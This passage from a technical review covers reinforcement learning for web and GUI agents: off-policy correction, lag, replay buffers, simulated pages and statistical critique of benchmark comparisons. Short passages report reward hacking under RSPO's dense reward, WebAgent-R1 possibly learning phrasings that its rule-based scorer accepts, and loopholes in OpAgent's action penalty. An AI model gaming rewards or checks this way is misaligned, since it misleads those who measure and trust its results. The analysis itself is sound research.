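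AReaL separates the two functions. It uses the policy that wrote the token, $\mu$, for the correction, and a recent policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, as the centre of the clip. For each token, training maximises

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(uA,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad u = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

In the example, the correction is 0.70/0.50, or 1.4, and the policy can now move the token's probability to anywhere between 56% and 84%.

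This *decoupled* loss comes from *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021), which tested it on 16 video games by deliberately delaying the data. With the ordinary PPO loss, even a short delay hurt performance. With the decoupled loss, performance hardly fell until the data were about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps. For very old data, however, centring the clip on the old policy had an advantage, because the restriction that slowed learning also kept it stable. Similarly, a lag of up to eight versions lowered AReaL's results by only about one point.

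*PipelineRL* (2025) reduces the lag by updating the model in the middle of an episode. The system loads new weights as soon as they are ready, and the agent continues with the next token. A long episode can therefore come from several versions of the model. The ratio can still be computed because the software records each token's probability when the token is written. In the best-sellers task, the click on "REPORTS" might come from a model three versions old, and the final answer from the current one.

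The main complication is the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid processing them again. After the weights change, the cache still contains results from the old version. Recomputing it slows generation. *PipelineRL* also leaves open whether it matters that the early tokens of a long sequence always have a high lag. This could be important for web agents, since an early choice, such as which menu to open, often determines whether the episode can succeed.

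The speed gain is also limited. With plenty of hardware, the bottleneck becomes the time the model takes to write a response and the time the environment takes to react, such as a website's loading time, which faster updates can't reduce.

### How much lag training can tolerate

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with a lag of ten updates. They capped the weight for each whole sequence at 8, the setting that had delayed failure longest among the clipping and masking methods they tried, but training still collapsed. The effective sample size fell first, then the policy moved sharply away from the one producing the data, and accuracy dropped.

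In a task with long contexts and several rounds of tool use, truncation failed at a lag of only two. This fits the calculation above, in which longer episodes make the weights less reliable, although the two experiments also differ in other ways. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model called ROME, similarly reports that plain REINFORCE worked for single-turn reasoning but did worse in large-scale asynchronous training of agents. ROME's developers therefore used truncated weights.

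Huang and colleagues' remedy is to learn more cautiously from unreliable batches. They multiply the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size relative to its on-policy value, so if the effective sample size falls to a quarter of that value, the learning rate halves. They also choose the baseline that minimises the noise:

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

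Here $g_i$ is the gradient of episode $i$'s log probability. An episode with a large weight and a large gradient affects the update most, so it also affects the baseline most. If all the weights and gradients are the same size, the formula gives the group average that GRPO uses.

With both changes and a lag of two updates, the tool-using model matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. On other tasks, training remained stable with lags of up to 128 updates. Data that old may still be less useful than fresh data, because a smaller learning rate also reduces how much the model learns from each batch.

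### When two programs disagree about one model

Some of the trouble that developers attribute to old data may instead come from a mismatch between two programs. Most systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to update the weights. The two do the arithmetic slightly differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. The difference is easy to miss because many systems recalculate the old probabilities with the training program, which makes the ratio of new to old probabilities exactly 1 at the first update. Yao, Liu and colleagues showed that this mismatch makes supposedly on-policy training off-policy. They recommend correcting for it with truncated importance weights, which compare the two programs' probabilities, and several widely used training frameworks have added them.

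Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, distinguish this mismatch from lag. They found that the effect of lag changes smoothly and importance weights can correct it, while the mismatch between programs fluctuates and persists despite the weights. They therefore make both programs calculate exactly the same probabilities. Their method, REINFORCE Zero, then uses each token's ratio without clipping and rejects no samples. Training stayed stable for 20,000 updates, and an agent that used tools still learned at a lag of 64. Training steps were 2.4 times as fast as in synchronous training with the same aligned programs. Aligning the programs slows text generation moderately, by 8.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

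This result makes it less likely that age alone caused the collapse at a lag of ten. Huang and colleagues mention that differences between the training and generation programs can lower the effective sample size even without any lag, so their experiments were probably affected by both these differences and the lag. A developer whose asynchronous run collapses should therefore compare the two programs' probabilities on the same tokens before blaming the age of the data.

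The number of updates is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Sixty-four updates with a small learning rate can change it less than two with a large one, so a limit on the number of updates that worked in one system may be too strict or too loose in another. The effective sample size is a more direct measure, and the software can calculate it from probabilities it already has. None of these experiments used web browsing, where episodes are longer than most mathematical solutions and the environment also changes.

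### MolmoWeb 2

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, has applied asynchronous training to live websites. Its MolmoWeb 2 agents, announced on 2 December 2026 in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026), come in three sizes from 4 to 27 billion parameters, build on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and work from screenshots. After two rounds of imitation, the agents practised on real websites, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged each complete episode. The model learned from finished episodes while other browsers were still running, which made each training step about three times as fast, according to the Dutch news report *Ai2 deelt het complete recept van een AI-agent die zelf websites bedient* (WATTBA, 2026).

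The largest agent's success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose from 64.8% to 75.3% after reinforcement learning, a gain of just over 30 of the benchmark's 300 tasks. This is good evidence that asynchronous training can work on live websites at large scale. *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a forum post, reports 20,000 training tasks, about nine times as many as OpenWebRL used.

The size of the gain is less certain. According to the same post, an appendix to Ai2's technical report gives the 27-billion-parameter agent's score on Online-Mind2Web as 63.0% (95% confidence interval 57.3% to 68.3%) rather than 75.3%. The two scores on Odysseys, a benchmark of long browsing tasks, also differ, at 46.0% and 34.5%. The post's author suspects that the evaluation settings were different, which seems likely because 75.3% is well outside the interval. The gap between the two Online-Mind2Web scores is larger than the reported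 gain from reinforcement learning, so the gain is meaningful only if the scores before and after training come from the same settings. The agent also attempted each benchmark only once, so the interval doesn't include the variation between runs.

The threefold speed-up is in time per training step. If the agent learns less from older episodes, the gain in learning per hour is less than threefold. To measure that gain, Ai2 would need a synchronous run with the same tasks, judge and number of hours for comparison.

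### When the website changes

Importance weights correct for a change in the policy but not for a change in the website. The site's response probabilities cancel only if they are the same for old and new episodes. If the site has changed, the correct weight has an additional factor:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}$$

The software has no access to either of these probabilities. If the shop has removed its reports menu, the new probability of seeing that menu is zero, and so is the correct weight of every stored episode that passes through it. Filters based on the policy can't detect this. The current policy may still assign a high probability to the old click on the old page, so WebRL's perplexity filter could keep it.

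An old episode can still be useful after a website changes. Suppose an agent reported a price of $49 and the price has since risen to $59. If the old page is still in the stored history, the episode teaches the model to copy the price from the page, which is still correct. Old episodes are riskier for an agent like WebAgent-R1, which replaces earlier pages with placeholders. If it read the price three pages earlier and didn't write a note, training on its answer teaches the model to produce "$49" from memory. A fresh episode can teach the same bad habit, but the remembered price is current.

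Layout changes affect agents differently depending on what they read. Ai2 (2026) argues that the first MolmoWeb won't break when a site changes its HTML, because it works from screenshots. This is true if the page still looks the same. But if the shop moves its reports menu from the left sidebar to the top of the page, the screenshot changes too, and recorded clicks at the old coordinates become misleading if the agent has learned to click there without looking for the menu.

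Episodes become outdated as updates change the policy and as the website changes over time. Those in an asynchronous queue are usually minutes old, so changes to the site hardly matter, even if the policy has been updated many times since. A buffer kept for weeks on live websites has both problems, as do demonstrations, which are often the oldest training data. DigiRL found that a policy without further training got worse within days as websites and apps changed. Developers who store episodes from live sites should therefore record each episode's date and model version, and limit its age by both measures.

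Developers can also use technical failures to find outdated data. OpenWebRL can blacklist a site when its pages repeatedly fail to load, so that future training avoids it. In a system with a replay buffer, developers could use the same blacklist to find stored episodes from sites the agent can no longer visit.

Resetting a self-hosted site almost entirely removes the problem of pages changing after an episode is stored. If WebArena's scripts restore the shop to its original state, an episode stored last month shows the same pages as a fresh one. Experiments on WebArena therefore mainly test the effect of the policy's age, and they probably make stored episodes look better than they would on live websites.

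If a site isn't reset between episodes, even fresh episodes can come from the wrong version of it. Vattikonda and colleagues' agents failed on a homepage that another agent had altered, so their episodes were on-policy but came from a page that no user would see. OpenWebRL's isolated containers can't prevent this, because they don't undo changes to the website itself. A comment that an agent posts on a live forum is still there when the next episode starts.

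### The log-out argument

Wei and colleagues argue for on-policy training mainly with a log-out example, which involves this kind of change. If the stored episodes never include a log-out, the agent can't learn from them to log back in before editing the user's profile.

Importance weights can't fill this gap, because they only reweight episodes already in the store. The argument is therefore sound for a fixed store of old episodes, such as the one Digi-Q uses, but much weaker for a buffer that the developer keeps refreshing. Once the current policy starts to log out, its episodes enter the buffer and training can draw on them. Training on fresh episodes has the same gap if the current policy never logs out.

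The example also depends on one task affecting the next. If every episode starts from a restored site with a new, logged-in browser session, logging out in one episode does not affect the profile task in another. The difficulty remains only when a task requires both steps in the same episode or the developer deliberately carries the session over between tasks.

The argument is stronger against a buffer that stores only successes. The first time the agent is logged out unexpectedly, it will probably fail, so the episode won't enter the buffer. WebRL would train on that failure only in the phase when it happened, and would then have no stored example of a logged-out page until the agent logged back in and finished a task. GRPO has a similar problem with fresh episodes, since it learns nothing about logging back in until an attempt in a group succeeds.

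## Adding stored or simulated episodes to on-policy training

When every fresh attempt at a task fails, all the rewards in the group are the same, which gives GRPO no training signal. OpenWebRL discards such groups, so the browsing that produced them doesn't contribute to training. Several systems for desktops and phones instead keep GRPO's fresh groups and add stored successes. Another approach reduces the resources needed for each episode by replacing the website with a simulation.

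### One stored success among eight attempts

Suppose the agent fails all eight attempts at the best-sellers task, but the buffer holds a success from an earlier version of the model. Replacing one failure with the stored success raises the mean reward from 0 to 0.125. The stored success then gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven remaining failures gets −0.38, as in any group with one success in eight.

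The swap matters most for hard tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, so most of its signal on that task would come from the buffer. The share of groups with no success falls to 17% at a 20% success rate and to 0.4% at 50%, so the agent relies less on stored episodes as it improves.

The policy gradient shows what such a group teaches. Write $g(\tau)$ for the sum of the gradients of the log probabilities of an episode's actions, $\tau^+$ for the stored success and $p$ for the current success rate on the task. Over all the episodes the current policy might produce, $g$ averages to zero, so over its failures alone it averages $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. If the software treats the stored episode as fresh, and ignoring the averaging over turns and tokens, the expected update from the group is

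$$\frac{2.65}{8}\left[\,g(\tau^+) + \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p}\,\right]$$

The second term is an ordinary policy gradient, which raises the success rate. But $\nabla_\theta p$ equals $p$ times the average of $g$ over the policy's own successes, so at a success rate of 1% it is about a hundredth the size of a typical success's gradient. So on the hardest tasks, the swap is behaviour cloning on one old success, plus noise from the seven failures.

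This also causes the bias. The update treats the stored episode as if the current policy produced it one time in eight, when it may do so one time in a hundred or less. Imitating a real success should still help with that task, but the stored episode may include detours, and large changes towards unlikely actions can disturb other skills. A false success is worse because it doesn't teach the agent the task, so the agent keeps failing and the software keeps bringing back the same false success with an advantage of +2.65.

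The importance ratio can reduce the bias, depending on which probabilities the software puts in the denominator. Suppose the older policy gave a token a probability of 50%, and the current one gives it 10%. If the denominator is the older policy's probability, the ratio is 0.2 and the token gets a fifth of its usual weight in the update. That is closer to the correct weight, but it weakens training on skills the agent has lost. If the software instead recalculates the old probabilities with the latest model, the ratio starts at 1 and the token gets its full weight.

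### Replay on desktops and phones

In Agentic Replay Policy Optimization (*ARPO*), Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) store the agent's successes separately for each task and drop the oldest when the buffer is full. If all eight fresh attempts at a task fail, they replace one with a randomly chosen stored success from that task. They use GRPO's loss without a KL penalty or a separate correction for stored episodes.

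They trained UI-TARS-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that works from screenshots, on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks with programmed checks. Replay can't help with a task the agent has never solved, so they first ran 16 attempts at every task and kept 128 with at least one success each.

The agent completed 23.5% of OSWorld tasks before training, 26.0% after training with plain GRPO, and 29.9% after training with replay. However, a later comparison in the same paper gives 27.3% for the replay version, which would reduce its lead over plain GRPO from about 14 tasks to 5. The test tasks include the 128 used for training.

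A smaller experiment separates the two. Lu and colleagues trained on 32 tasks and tested on those and on 96 others:

| Agent | 32 training tasks | 96 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| GRPO | 68.8% | 52.1% |
| GRPO with replay | 81.3% | 56.3% |

Replay added four solved tasks in each column. On the training tasks, this came on top of a large gain from GRPO, but on the other tasks it only brought the agent back to about its starting score. The stored successes seem to help the agent master tasks it practises, but there is little evidence that they teach skills it can use elsewhere.

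With the same tasks and number of episodes, an agent trained only by imitating stored successes scored 21.8% on OSWorld, slightly worse than it did without training.

*MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses replay in every update, not only when a group fails. It ranks the episodes from each round by advantage and adds the top ones, apparently the top quarter, to a buffer of 256. This favours successes on hard tasks. In a group of 16, a lone success has an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for a success in an evenly split group. Shorter successes also rank higher, because a success that takes twice as many steps as the shortest one on the same task earns half the reward.

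Each batch mixes fresh episodes with the stored ones that have the highest advantages, and training again uses the GRPO loss. The proportions are unclear because the paper describes a share $\gamma$ as coming from the buffer but lists $\gamma = 1$ among its settings, which would leave no fresh episodes. The software also discards the worst failures until at most two remain for each success, and eventually drops tasks on which the agent keeps failing.

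Xu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested the agent on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks. The results are averages of three runs.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full MobileRL | 71.1% |
| Without replay | 63.6% |
| Without the reward for shorter successes | 69.1% |
| Without either | 58.5% |
| Without dropping hopeless tasks | 64.8% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.8% |

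Replay raised the score by 7.5 points, or about nine tasks, and the gap began to grow after about seven updates, once the buffer had filled. With both replay and the reward for shorter successes removed, training collapsed after about 30 updates. These results are the clearest evidence for adding replay to GRPO, although the training tasks are variations on the test tasks with different details and starting states.

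*Efficient Multi-turn RL for GUI Agents via Decoupled Training* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes DART-GUI, which collects successes on hard tasks before training starts. When every fresh attempt at a task fails, DART-GUI adds a random stored success to the batch. It averages reward over steps instead of episodes, so the steps of a short success get a larger advantage. If a 10-step success joins eight 30-step failures, each step of the success gets an advantage of +4.90 and each step of a failure gets −0.20.

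The method uses the GRPO loss with a truncated importance weight, and applies it only to the 80% of steps where the model is least certain. The weight is mainly meant to correct for differences between the program that generates text and the one that updates the model. Without it, the success rate on a set of training tasks fell from 55% to almost zero after step 60. Li and colleagues also intend the weight to correct for the fact that the stored successes come from a different policy. This works only if the software keeps the probabilities that policy gave to its own actions.

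On 22 tasks that the agent had never solved, the success rate rose from 0% to 46% with the pool. GRPO gets no signal from such tasks, so the pool probably accounts for much of the gain, but the published numerical ablations test only the other additions. On all of OSWorld, DART-GUI reached 42.1%, up from 27.5%. It trained on 203 of the benchmark's tasks, more than half.

All three systems were tested on desktops or phones, not on websites. OSWorld includes some tasks in the Chrome browser, but none of these experiments shows how much replay would add to a web agent such as WebAgent-R1. The case for replay should be strongest when the agent fails at most of its tasks, which is when OpenWebRL's method of discarding groups does worst.

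### Choosing which episodes to replay

These systems replay successes because successes are scarce, but other selection rules are possible. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says it is an open question which past episodes to replay. One method it describes, RLEP, mixes verified successes from earlier training runs into every update. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) separately assesses whether the agent can still learn from a stored group and whether the group still fits the current policy. A group from an hour ago may fit well but cover a task the agent now always solves, while an older group may cover a task the agent still fails but contain actions it would no longer take.

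It also matters whether stored episodes replace fresh ones. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) keep the whole fresh batch and add individual stored episodes with large advantages. Their method beat plain GRPO on maths problems at three model sizes. They warn that language models change quickly with each update, so stored episodes soon become stale and can destabilise training.

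### Replaying episodes from a different agent

The agent's own past successes can only repeat what it has already found. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, short for reward-swap policy optimization, fill the buffer with episodes from a copy of the agent that has learned to behave differently. They tested this on ALFWorld and on WebShop, the simulated shopping site. One cycle works as follows:

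1. The software copies the agent and trains the copy for three updates on a *dense reward*, a score for every step. The scores come from a second model that has learned to split an episode's final reward among its steps.

2. The copy attempts a batch of tasks. The software replaces the dense rewards on these episodes with the real outcomes and stores the episodes.

3. The original agent trains for three updates on real outcomes. Seven-eighths of each batch are its own fresh episodes, and the rest are the stored episodes with the highest rewards.

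4. The software empties the buffer, and the next cycle begins with the updated agent.

The dense reward only guides exploration. When Liu and colleagues trained an agent on this reward alone, the reward kept rising while the agent's success rate rose and then fell, a case of reward hacking.

For stored episodes, RSPO centres the clipping range on the original agent's probabilities just before the update rather than on the copy's. AReaL does much the same for old data.

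The WebShop results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the stored episodes | Which ones training uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | None | 65.1% |
| Copy trained on dense rewards | Highest reward | 70.6% |
| Copy trained on dense rewards | Groups with the most varied rewards | 63.0% |
| Copy trained on dense rewards | Random | 12.8% |
| Copy trained on real outcomes | Highest reward | 64.1% |
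| The agent's own history | Highest reward | 57.0% |

Sampling randomly from the buffer badly destabilized training, even though only an eighth of each batch came from it. Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to failed episodes, which make up most of the buffer early in training. WebRL's buffer stores only successful episodes for a similar reason.

Replaying the agent's own past episodes did worse than no replay, which seems to contradict ARPO and MobileRL. One likely reason is that an agent trained with GRPO already succeeds on about 65% of WebShop tasks by the end of training. At that rate, all eight attempts at a typical task would fail only about once in 4,000 groups, so the agent seldom needs a stored success. The stored episodes also replaced fresh ones, whereas ARPO replaces only a failure in a group that had no signal. Yoo and colleagues add stored episodes to the fresh batch,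 so they don't lose any fresh ones.

The 5.5-point gain from the dense-reward copy is about the size of the variation between runs (standard deviations of 4.3 and 5.9 points). It is more convincing that RSPO also improved PPO and GiGPO, and did so with a 7-billion-parameter model too, by 2.0 to 6.5 points on WebShop. In separate runs, buffer shares of a sixteenth or an eighth beat GRPO, while shares of a quarter or a half did worse.

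However, RSPO requires more browsing than GRPO. In each cycle, training the copy takes 42 groups of episodes, filling the buffer takes 28, and training the original agent takes 42. That makes 112 groups for three updates of the final agent, compared with 48 for GRPO. The published comparison uses the same amount of data for each update of the final agent, so it leaves out the copy's episodes. Plain GRPO with 2.3 times as much browsing would be a fairer baseline.

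### Practising on imagined pages

Simulation reduces the amount of browsing needed for training. *DynaWeb* trains a *world model*, a language model that predicts how a web page will respond to an action. The agent then practises on the predicted pages instead of a real website.

The world model starts from GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and is trained on recorded browsing. Because most actions change only part of a page, it learns to predict the change instead of the whole next page. For a click on "REPORTS", it might predict that a menu of reports opens. It then applies that change to the current accessibility tree to produce the next one. The simulated episodes last at most five steps and can start in the middle of a recorded task. When an episode ends, a model judges whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 0 or 1.

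Simulated episodes are on-policy because the current agent chooses every action, but the simulated pages may be wrong. Importance weights can't correct for that, just as they can't correct for a real site that has changed. The agent may also be rewarded for a false answer. If a simulated shop displays three invented best-sellers, an agent that reports them as shown may receive a reward of 1. The episode can still teach the agent where to look.

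To limit such problems, DynaWeb replaces half of the simulated episodes with real demonstrations. Its loss treats these demonstrations as if the agent had produced them, the same simplification as giving a stored success a ratio of 1. The loss uses one importance ratio per episode, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If every token in a 2,000-token episode has become 1% more likely, this ratio is 1.01, whereas multiplying the token ratios would give $4\times10^8$.

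On WebArena's self-hosted sites, DynaWeb raised its agent's success rate from 15.8% to 31.0%, compared with 26.7% for an agent trained with WebRL. On WebVoyager's live sites, DynaWeb's agent scored 28.9% before training and 38.7% after, though another comparison in the paper gives 35.4% for the trained agent. WebRL's agent scored 32.6%. The two agents had different starting points and demonstrations, so these results don't isolate the effect of using simulation instead of real browsing.

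In the ablations, an agent trained only on simulated episodes did worse than one trained only by imitation. When about 40% of the data was real, the agent did much better than the imitation-trained one, and more real data added little. The world model also needed its own training, because the agent reached only 20.9% on WebArena when the original GPT-oss-120b was the simulator.

Episodes of four or five steps worked best, perhaps because longer ones give the world model more chances to make a serious error. In its test data, about 36% of actions led to an entirely new page, and about 12% of those predictions were completely wrong, so about 4% of all steps had a serious error. If the errors are independent, about 20% of five-step episodes and 36% of ten-step episodes contain at least one. WebArena's expert solutions average about ten steps, so simulations of this quality are better suited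 to practising parts of a task than whole tasks.

### Saved pages and saved states

A simulation can also serve real pages from a local store. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes a research agent trained this way. The agent answers questions by sending queries to a search engine and reading the results, but it doesn't click through websites. A single attempt can take more than 100 searches, and a training run about 10 million, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026). Commercial search services charge for these queries and limit how many an agent can send per second.

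Before training, the software predicts what an agent is likely to search for on each question and downloads the relevant pages once. During training, the agent searches only this collection.

| | Live search | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average wait for searches per episode | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

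The untrained model scored 27.5%. Local training cost about 260 times less in search fees with no loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues also found that a weaker local search engine made the agent search more persistently and led to higher accuracy on the live web.

A browser agent would gain less from the same method. A search agent only reads, so a saved page is as useful as the original. But a saved copy of a shop's site can't run a report when the agent enters dates, or add a product to a cart. For tasks like these, a developer needs working software behind the pages, as in WebArena, or a model that predicts the site's response, as in DynaWeb.

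A developer who controls the environment can save its state partway through a task. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses such checkpoints to train agents from intermediate points without repeating the earlier steps. In the best-sellers task, an agent that keeps mistyping the end date could start each attempt with the report form already open. The attempts would still be fresh, but each would take about half as many steps. This does not work on a live website, where the developer can restore the browser but not the shop's database.

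Recorded expert episodes can also replace some live interaction. In *Experience-driven Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning for GUI Agents* (2026), Lu, Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 public recordings to raise their base model's success rate on AndroidWorld by 12.0 points. MobileRL's online training added about 14 points to a model already trained on demonstrations, but it took more than 40 hours on many virtual phones.

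## What the published comparisons show

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of fresh and stored episodes on web tasks. They list WebAgent-R1's results on WebArena-Lite beside those of five other methods for training Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | All 165 tasks | GitLab | Shop administration | Shop | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 36.8% | 33.3% |
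| Filtered cloning | 23.0% | 20.0% | 31.4% | 8.9% | 52.6% | 23.3% |
| AWR | 28.5% | 26.7% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| DigiRL | 30.3% | 26.7% | 37.1% | 17.8% | 57.9% | 33.3% |
| WebRL | 42.4% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 31.1% | 63.2% | 36.7% |
| WebAgent-R1 | 44.8% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.4% | 47.4% | 23.1% |

WebAgent-R1, the only method here that trains on fresh episodes alone, solved 74 tasks, and WebRL solved 70. WebAgent-R1 did better on three of the five sites, with its largest lead on the shop (20 tasks to 14), while WebRL did better on the forum and the map.

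The first five rows match Qi and colleagues' published results exactly. For each baseline, Wei and colleagues took the higher of the published score and their own reproduction. This favors the baselines, but it means that a different group trained and tested each of the top two agents.

WebRL and WebAgent-R1 also seem to have sorted the tasks differently. WebRL's map scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 30, and WebAgent-R1's to whole numbers out of 26. Two of WebAgent-R1's 74 successes also fall outside the five columns. Even if both of those were map tasks under WebRL's sorting, WebAgent-R1 would have solved only 8 of the 30, compared with WebRL's 11.

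### A lead of four tasks

If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.448\times0.552 + 0.424\times0.576}{165}} \approx 0.055$$

WebAgent-R1 leads WebRL by 2.4 points, which is less than half the standard error of the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in WebRL's favour to 13 in WebAgent-R1's.

Treating the two agents' results as independent is pessimistic, because both attempted the same tasks. A paired test uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. WebRL must have solved at least three forum tasks and three map tasks that WebAgent-R1 failed, so WebAgent-R1 must have solved at least ten that WebRL failed to finish four ahead. If two equally good agents differ on 16 tasks, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 happens 45% of the time, so the paired test doesn't show a reliable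 difference either. Even at this minimum rate of disagreement, a benchmark would need about 1,300 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size.

These calculations leave out variation from one training run or test setup to another, which can exceed 2.4 points. WebRL's score varied by 3 points depending on the prompt used to generate its tasks, and Wang and colleagues measured the released WebRL model at 3.6 points below its published score.

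In the table, WebRL solved 20 more tasks than DigiRL, a gap of 2.3 standard errors, and WebAgent-R1 solved 24 more, a gap of 2.8. Both are probably better than the DigiRL agent in this test, though that agent practised only on tasks from WebRL's first phase. The table doesn't show which of the top two is better.

### Where the 8B model started

WebAgent-R1's 8B model may already have been through WebRL's training. Wei and colleagues write in their appendix that reinforcement learning starts from a cloned model. But they also write that WebRL used extra data generated by GPT-4, and that for a fair comparison they started from WebRL's "publicly released checkpoint". They don't specify whether that checkpoint was the cloned model or the final one.

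The public releases suggest that Wei and colleagues used the final WebRL checkpoint rather than the cloned model. An April 2025 copy of Qi and colleagues' code repository lists three agent checkpoints, all trained with WebRL. It provides only the data and commands for training the cloned model. The model card for the 8B checkpoint, Zhipu AI's *WebRL-Llama-3.1-8B*, lists a success rate of 42.4% and the same score on every site as the finished WebRL agent. Wei and colleagues' reason for using the checkpoint is also consistent with it being the final one, because GPT-4o's tasks entered WebRL only after the cloning stage.

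Wei and colleagues' description of training fits a model that started from behavior cloning better. They report the same quick early rise in reward for the 8B model as for the 3B model, which did start from cloning. The finished WebRL model already solved 42% of the test tasks, so it would have had less of this early progress to make. It is still the more likely starting point, but the papers and the repository don't confirm this. Wei and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the starting model's score.

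If training on fresh episodes started from the finished model, it added four solved tasks to an agent that had already trained for eight phases with a replay buffer. The result would then show the effect of using fresh episodes after replay, not instead of it. The agent would also have stopped solving at least three forum tasks and three map tasks, which is the kind of forgetting WebRL's buffer is meant to prevent.

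If WebAgent-R1's training started from WebRL's cloned model, both methods had the same starting point, and WebAgent-R1 improved from 34 tasks to 74. That would be much stronger evidence for fresh episodes, though it still wouldn't show that they work better than replay.

WebAgent-R1's 3B model avoids this problem, since it started from ordinary behavior cloning. Training on fresh episodes raised the number of tasks it completed from 33 to 56. But neither group trained that model with WebRL, so there is no replay result for comparison.

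### Other differences between the two systems

WebAgent-R1 trains on rewards from WebArena's rules, and the same kinds of rules are used to score the test. It can therefore learn which phrasings the rules accept, and part of its score may reflect that. WebRL instead learns from a judge that matches those rules only about 80% of the time.

The training tasks also differ. WebAgent-R1 trains on the 647 WebArena tasks not used for testing, many of which probably share a template with a test task. WebRL trains on 4,000 tasks written by GPT-4o, 500 in each phase.

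WebAgent-R1 prompts the model to think before each action. Even without training, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 4.8% to 8.5% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.9% to 36.9%. The responses hardly got longer, but the number of turns rose from 7 to 11 for Llama and from 5 to 10 for o4-mini. Wei and colleagues also found that a higher turn limit improved prompted, behavior-cloned and reinforcement-trained agents. A fair comparison of fresh episodes and replay buffers therefore needs the same prompt and turn limit for both.

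WebAgent-R1 let several agents share one web server, a difference that may have held it back. *WEBSERV* (2025), which presents another environment for training web agents, criticises this setup because the agents can interfere with each other and make training unstable.

The most important unknown is how much browsing WebAgent-R1's training took, because Wei and colleagues don't report how many attempts they used per task or how many passes they made over the tasks. A single pass over the 647 tasks with eight attempts each would take 5,176 episodes. That is about as many as WebRL's whole run, which used 4,000 episodes across eight phases plus about 1,200 from the cloned model's first attempts at the demonstration tasks.

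Qi and colleagues rejected on-policy training, arguing that PPO needs too much data for WebArena, where interaction is slow. WebAgent-R1 shows that on-policy training can work there, but it doesn't give an episode count, so readers can't judge whether it needs too much data.

### Classifying the methods

Wei and colleagues classify the methods by four properties: learning by trial and error, training on-policy, using no replay buffer, and being "self-sufficient", which means needing no outside training signal. WebAgent-R1 is the only method they credit with all four. They credit WebRL with only trial and error, DigiRL with both trial and error and self-sufficiency, AWR with only self-sufficiency, and behaviour cloning with self-sufficiency and no replay buffer.

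The self-sufficiency column has errors. Wei and colleagues class WebRL as not self-sufficient because it relies on a trained judge and on tasks from GPT-4. By the same standard, DigiRL isn't self-sufficient, since its original version learns from Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments. The DigiRL agent in the WebArena-Lite comparison trained on GPT-4o's tasks, which have no checking program, so it also needed a model to judge its attempts. The AWR agent learned from episodes that WebRL's judge had labelled.

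Wei and colleagues are right that AWR did not learn by trial and error in this comparison, because Qi and colleagues trained it on a fixed set of episodes. The original AWR algorithm, however, alternates between collecting new episodes and training on stored ones.

WebAgent-R1's entry also needs qualifying, because the method starts from demonstrations and relies on checks that people wrote for each of the 647 tasks. If its 8B model began as the finished WebRL agent, its result also depends on WebRL's tasks from GPT-4o, its judge's verdicts and its replay buffer.

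### OpAgent

*OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Ant Group that trains with GRPO on live websites and a copy of WebArena. WebJudge, the judge introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*, gives each episode up to 5 points each for task completion, accurate actions and efficiency, rather than a binary reward. Because failed attempts can receive different scores, GRPO can learn from a group with no successes. The system discards episodes blocked by a login wall or a network failure.

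The software can also subtract a small penalty, such as 0.001, for an unhelpful action. It checks each action in a fixed order:

1. An action that fails to execute gets the penalty.
2. An action that changes the page's address gets none.
3. An action on a working element, such as a button or link, gets none.
4. An action that leaves the screen exactly the same gets the penalty.
5. For anything else, a vision-language model decides whether the action made progress, and the action gets the penalty if it didn't.

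With this order, an agent can keep clicking a button that has no effect, because it passes the third check each time and never reaches the fourth.

The penalty can also have a large effect despite its small size. If the software adds the penalties to the episode's total and WebJudge gives every attempt in a group the same score, the totals differ only by their penalties. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, differences of 0.001 would then produce advantages as large as those from a mix of success and failure.

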